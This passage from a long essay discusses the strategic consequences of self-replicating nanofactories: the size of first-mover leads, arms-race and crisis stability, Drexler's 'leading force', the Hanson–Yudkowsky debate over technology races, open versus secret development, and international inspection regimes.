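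Other products need tests that nobody can hurry. Engineers have to find out whether an aircraft wing cracks after years of use, and doctors whether an implant causes harm long after surgery. A nanofactory could make a thousand implants for a trial on its first day, which would make rare problems easier to detect, but doctors would still have to follow the patients for years to learn the long-term effects.

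## Who would gain control

Even if useful products took months to follow the first factory, its owners would still have a lead over everyone else. Their power would depend on how long that lead lasted and how much they could build during it.

Suppose two countries develop the same self-copying factory. Each begins with one, and in both countries the number doubles in a time D, but the first country starts earlier by a lead of L. For as long as both keep doubling, the first country has

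2^(L/D)

times as many factories as the second.

| Lead | Doubling daily | Doubling weekly | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2 times as many | 10% more | 0.2% more |
| One week | 128 times as many | 2 times as many | 1% more |
| 30 days | 1 billion times as many | 20 times as many | 6% more |

Ordinary industries grow more like the last column, or more slowly. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody won a lasting advantage from cars or computers. Benz and Ford got rich, but all developed countries now have cars and the balance of power didn't change. Going by the formula, one reason may be that even a lead of several years amounted to only a few doublings. So this history is reassuring about nanotechnology only if nanofactories also multiply slowly.

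The formula assumes that both countries' machines copy themselves at the same speed, but a small difference in speed can matter more than the lead. Suppose the first country has a fabricator that copies itself every 24 hours, and a week later the second country starts with one that copies itself every 20 hours. The second country catches up six weeks after the first one began, when each has only about four milligrams of fabricators and the first has not yet made anything useful.

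Neither government would know exactly how far ahead or behind it was. If the number of a rival's factories doubled daily and a spy agency was wrong by ten days about when the doubling started, its estimate of that number would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

### What a lead can't buy

Energy and materials eventually limit growth. Suppose each country can spare enough electricity to make a thousand tonnes of products a day. When the leader reached that limit, a rival one week behind and doubling its output daily would be making about eight tonnes a day. The leader would have a 128-fold advantage, but it couldn't expand further without more power, and the rival would catch up a week later unless the leader used that time to find more energy or stop the rival.

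The leader would also need useful products to make. As Yudkowsky pointed out, having many machines that can copy themselves is not the same as having weapons or a government. Design-ahead might supply the drawings, but people would still have to test the products, deliver them and keep them running. If that took six months, both countries' machines would probably have multiplied to the limits of their resources long before then, so better designs would matter more than an extra week of copying.

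Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997), then at the University of Maryland, argued that they would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. He doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal even then. A leader with 128 times as many factories would still have to worry about a few warheads getting through.

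### Drexler's leading force

Drexler thought in 1986 that a lead in developing assemblers could be decisive. He called whoever developed them first the "leading force", and expected some government or group of governments to control it. In the past, a country could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". His proposed assembler would copy itself in about 17 minutes, so a day would allow time for about 86 doublings, though any country would run out of materials long before then.

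He wanted the leading force to be a group of cooperating democracies, and he argued for this mainly by ruling out the alternatives. If the democracies banned the research at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no obvious boundary, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps. Inspectors could also easily miss a laboratory whose products were microscopic. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean fighting countries with nuclear weapons. A secret crash programme would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could.

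Drexler also considered sharing the technology equally with the Soviet Union. He thought this might be easier to negotiate than arms control, because both sides would be trying to build something together. But equality wouldn't make either side safe. Two gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn have equal power, but whoever shoots first can remove the threat.

His plan was for the democracies to keep a large enough lead that they wouldn't feel forced to rush. They would work as openly as they could, invite Soviet participation and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. They would use the time to develop "active shields", automated defences that would destroy dangerous machines much as an immune system destroys germs.

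But Drexler also expected the leading force to use its strength, if necessary, to stop opponents from catching up, which would be hard to do without threatening them. Rivals would have to accept permanent inferiority and trust every future government in the alliance to treat them well.

The plan also assumes that the democracies would act together and that governments would be in charge. The most advanced published work on the direct path now comes from a private company, CBN. A government might take over CBN if the company came close to building a nanofactory. In 2008 Carl Shulman, whom Hanson quotes, made a similar argument about emulated human researchers. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a profit-making firm in control of that technology.

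### Power inside a country

A government could also use nanotechnology against its own people. Drexler pointed out that rulers have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did the work, an oppressive government would have less reason to keep its people alive or content. Cheap, tiny surveillance devices would make resistance harder. Drexler therefore thought it essential that no oppressive state led in developing the technology.

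Democracies would face a similar question about who owned the factories. Treder (2005) warned in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that rival groups within a country could arm themselves, leading to coups, civil wars or the break-up of the state. If large specialised plants made most nanofactories, as Hall predicted, the plants' owners could also gain power without using force, by deciding who received a nanofactory and what it could make.

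### An arms race between equals

Gubrud thought it more likely that several countries would develop nanotechnology at about the same time. He expected the cost to rise steeply the earlier a country tried to develop it, so even a huge national effort would gain only a few years' lead. This worried him because he didn't think a balance between equally advanced countries would be stable.

Strategists call an arms race stable if a country gains little by building weapons faster than its rival, and a crisis stable if neither side gains much by attacking first. Gubrud thought self-copying factories would undermine both kinds of stability.

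He considered factories that double every 15 minutes. Each doubling a country missed would cut its forces by about half relative to its rival's, so a one-hour delay would put it behind by a factor of 16. He thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A government that suspected its rival had started would therefore be under great pressure to start too. The weaker side might begin early and in secret, and the stronger side might attack when it saw the weaker one catching up.

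Once both sides had built up large forces, their machines at sea and in space would be very close together. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, while the defender's warning would take time to travel from one machine to the next. As the forces became more crowded, each strike would take less time and the advantage of striking first would grow.

The pressure to respond within an hour depends on the 15-minute figure, which is very optimistic for an early factory, as Gubrud recognised. In Phoenix's plan, the later doublings take at least 15 hours each. At that speed, a delay of one hour would put a country only about 5% behind, but a delay of three days would put it behind by a factor of 28. Its leaders would have time to check a report and telephone their rivals, but not enough time for ordinary diplomacy.

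Treder thought nanotechnology would also weaken trade as a reason for peace. Countries that made everything they needed from local materials would have less to lose by quarrelling with their former suppliers. The danger is smaller if Hanson is right that specialised factories trading with each other will outproduce self-sufficient ones, because countries would still do better by trading.

*Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) argues that arms races aren't inevitable. Of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. But a country has to make a special effort to build nuclear weapons, whereas nanofactories would spread because they made useful goods. Many countries would then have most of the equipment for a rapid military build-up without deciding to prepare for one. That would make restraint harder to verify,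 even if most governments wanted it.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson argued in his 2008 essay "Total Tech Wars" that expecting a race can help to start one. The essay was mainly about emulated researchers, but he was replying to Yudkowsky's scenarios, which also involved nanotechnology.

Hanson wrote that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest. The contest becomes a total war when a substantial group believes that the other side will accept only complete victory. That group then refuses to share its technology and stops tolerating disagreement at home. Its rivals see this and have good reason to do the same, even if they wanted peace at first.

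He added that a major new technology makes the outcome of any existing conflict less certain, which gives hope to the losing side and frightens the winning side. Governments also tend to overestimate the advantage of being first, and have wasted a lot of money on technological races as a result.

Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a fictional race to develop nanotechnology in which Japan leads, Europe is second and the United States is trying to catch up. Military strategists play out nanotechnology wars in their journals and on computers, and "come away shaken". If each government sees its rivals' war games as evidence of their plans, the games could lead to an actual conflict.

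Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" because one side could win everything without any fighting. Hanson replied that if everything is at stake, it doesn't much matter whether the winners shoot the losers or let them starve. Yudkowsky then described three possibilities. Progress might be so smooth that nobody could dominate, even if everyone kept secrets. Progress might be steep enough for a leader to dominate through compound growth, but only if the participants didn't share their advances. Finally, a single discovery might let someone take over even after years of sharing.

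Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the last group and nanotechnology probably in the middle one, the only group for which he accepted that a prophecy could fulfil itself. The two men's views on nanotechnology were therefore closer than their argument might suggest, because Hanson's warning would apply to it if Yudkowsky had classified it correctly.

However, sharing would have to be very fast to work. If factories doubled daily and partners exchanged improvements once a month, a partner that got the improvement that made copying possible a month before another could end up with a billion times as many factories. To stay within a factor of two, they would have to start copying within a day of each other. Sharing is much more useful if it begins years earlier, so that all the partners have working machines and trained engineers before the last stage.

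### A secret project or an open one

Phoenix came to prefer an open community of hobbyists and academics to a secret government project. This was partly a preference for giving whoever developed advanced nanotechnology first a shorter lead over everyone else.

In the 2014 conversation with GiveWell, he gave two reasons to fear a long one. He thought it would be much easier to attack with nanofactories than to defend against them. He also expected new kinds of attack and defence to appear too quickly for countries to rely on mutual deterrence, as the nuclear powers had. A country might therefore decide to destroy a rival's technological base, or force the rival to accept intrusive surveillance, before the rival had a nanofactory.

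The open route would probably begin with self-assembling DNA. Phoenix expected a stage lasting perhaps five to ten years in which small motors could arrange billions of molecules a second. If each molecule weighed as much as a hundred carbon atoms, a machine arranging a billion a second would still need about 16,000 years to make a gram. People would have years to study a working technology before it could produce anything in bulk.

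Openness would help less in the last stage. Phoenix expected many more people to join the field once there was general agreement that it could succeed. At that point a government could take the published results and finish the work in secret. Its rivals would know nearly as much, so its lead might be a few months instead of several years. But if factories doubled daily, even a one-month lead would be enormous. The open route reduces the risk of one country dominating only if open researchers keep up with the secret projects until the end.

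The open route would also give the technology to more people, some of whom might be dangerous, and Phoenix wasn't certain it was safe enough. He suggested that a private funder bring experts together to judge whether a secret project would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous for hobbyists to develop. If they favoured the open route, the funder could hire a few scientists to design cheap tools and projects for hobby groups, much as RepRap had done for 3D printing. Phoenix thought total spending on APM at the time was only around $1 million a year, so a modest sum might have influenced which route the field took.

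### Factories with limits

Much of the early public discussion concerned accidents such as "grey goo", in which tiny machines escape, feed on their surroundings and copy themselves until they have destroyed living things. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that this fear had distracted from more serious problems, including strategic competition. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which he had just published with Phoenix, argued that manufacturers don't need self-replicating machines of this kind, and that systems that couldn't replicate by themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

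Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to prevent machines from copying themselves in the wild. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines have to receive their instructions from outside, so they stop when the signal stops. In a "vitamin architecture", they need a material that they can't make or find in nature.

These designs would protect people from a runaway machine but not from its owner, who controls the signal and can buy the material. To limit the owner, someone else would have to control the supply. Suppose an international agency made an essential part and sold only enough for the world's factories to double once a year. A week's lead would then mean having about 1% more factories, even if the factories could copy themselves in a day. But any country that stockpiled the part, or learned to make it, could start doubling its factories daily while the others waited for deliveries. The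 agreement would have to include inspections, and countries would have a very strong incentive to cheat.

Drexler had also proposed controls on products. The leading force would give the public "limited assemblers", which could make houses, cars and computers but not weapons or unrestricted assemblers. Scientists would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, each with millions of assemblers in a space no wider than a human hair. They could test any design inside, but trying to open the laboratory would destroy its contents. Drexler hoped that other groups would have less reason to develop assemblers themselves if they already had most of the benefits.

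This might slow the spread of dangerous machines, but it would also give the leading force control over what everyone else could make. Other countries would have to trust that it followed the same rules. A country that feared being cut off might want its own unrestricted factories for that reason alone.

### Inspections and agreements

Gubrud thought that inspectors would find it very difficult to enforce a ban on nanotechnology in weapons, but that they could watch for a large military build-up. Countries would let their treaty partners install monitoring equipment on their territory to check that nobody was making huge quantities of arms or preparing the facilities to do so.

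Electricity use would reveal a build-up only late, because a small workshop needs no more power than a large house. If output doubled daily, inspectors who watched only power stations might have about a week between the first clear sign and a full build-up, so they would also need to monitor laboratories, feedstock and factories.

Gubrud wanted governments to agree on these arrangements while they were still at peace, because a country might withdraw from a weak agreement as soon as a serious crisis began. He also proposed banning weapons in space by treaty and settling in advance who owned the resources at sea and in space that nanotechnology would make worth exploiting. He thought the only way to avoid a confrontation in the long run was a single international security system, with countries keeping their own local laws.

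In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix similarly thought the dangers might require some form of international regulation. Treder rejected a complete ban, which he thought would be impractical and waste enormous benefits, and he also rejected waiting to see what happened. But the authority that enforced the rules could become a danger too. Treder and Phoenix included worldwide oppressive government among the possible catastrophes, and Umbrello and Baum point out that such a government would be very hard to remove because it would have no outside competitors. An international agency would therefore need limits on its power, such as inspectors from rival countries who could check its factories as well as everyone else's.

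### Would the benefits outweigh the harms?

Umbrello and Baum tried to judge the overall effect of APM by adding up its effects on material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, plus any effects they hadn't identified. They estimated whether each effect would be good or bad and roughly how much it mattered, but didn't put numbers on any of them.

They expected the largest benefit to be environmental, because APM could make solar power much cheaper and help remove carbon dioxide from the air. They expected only modest gains from greater wealth, since extra goods do less for people who are already fairly rich. Surveillance could help catch terrorists or keep a dictator in power, so they were unsure whether its overall effect would be good or bad. The main harms were that small violent groups could obtain powerful weapons and that faster computers could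 make an AI takeoff more abrupt.

Umbrello and Baum were more hopeful than Gubrud about military affairs. They noted that most countries want weapons that are more precise and do less unintended damage. If APM made such weapons cheap, the nuclear powers might feel able to give up their nuclear arsenals. Gubrud thought a country that was falling behind would be more likely to enlarge its nuclear arsenal than to give it up, because it would have no other protection against a more advanced rival. Umbrello and Baum's outcome is more likely if the nuclear powers develop APM at about the same time and trust one another, and Gubrud's is more likely if one of them is clearly ahead.

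Umbrello and Baum tentatively concluded that APM would do more good than harm, but stressed that this conclusion could easily change. Since then, solar power has become much cheaper without APM, which reduces APM's largest benefit. AI has also advanced so far on conventional chips that APM may make less difference to the risk from AI.

Their method also leaves out how suddenly APM would arrive. They estimated each effect separately and acknowledged that this ignored connections between them. A slow transition would give governments time to deal with the effects one by one. But if one country gained a decisive lead, its government could decide who received cheap energy, whom to monitor with the surveillance devices and which other countries could have factories.
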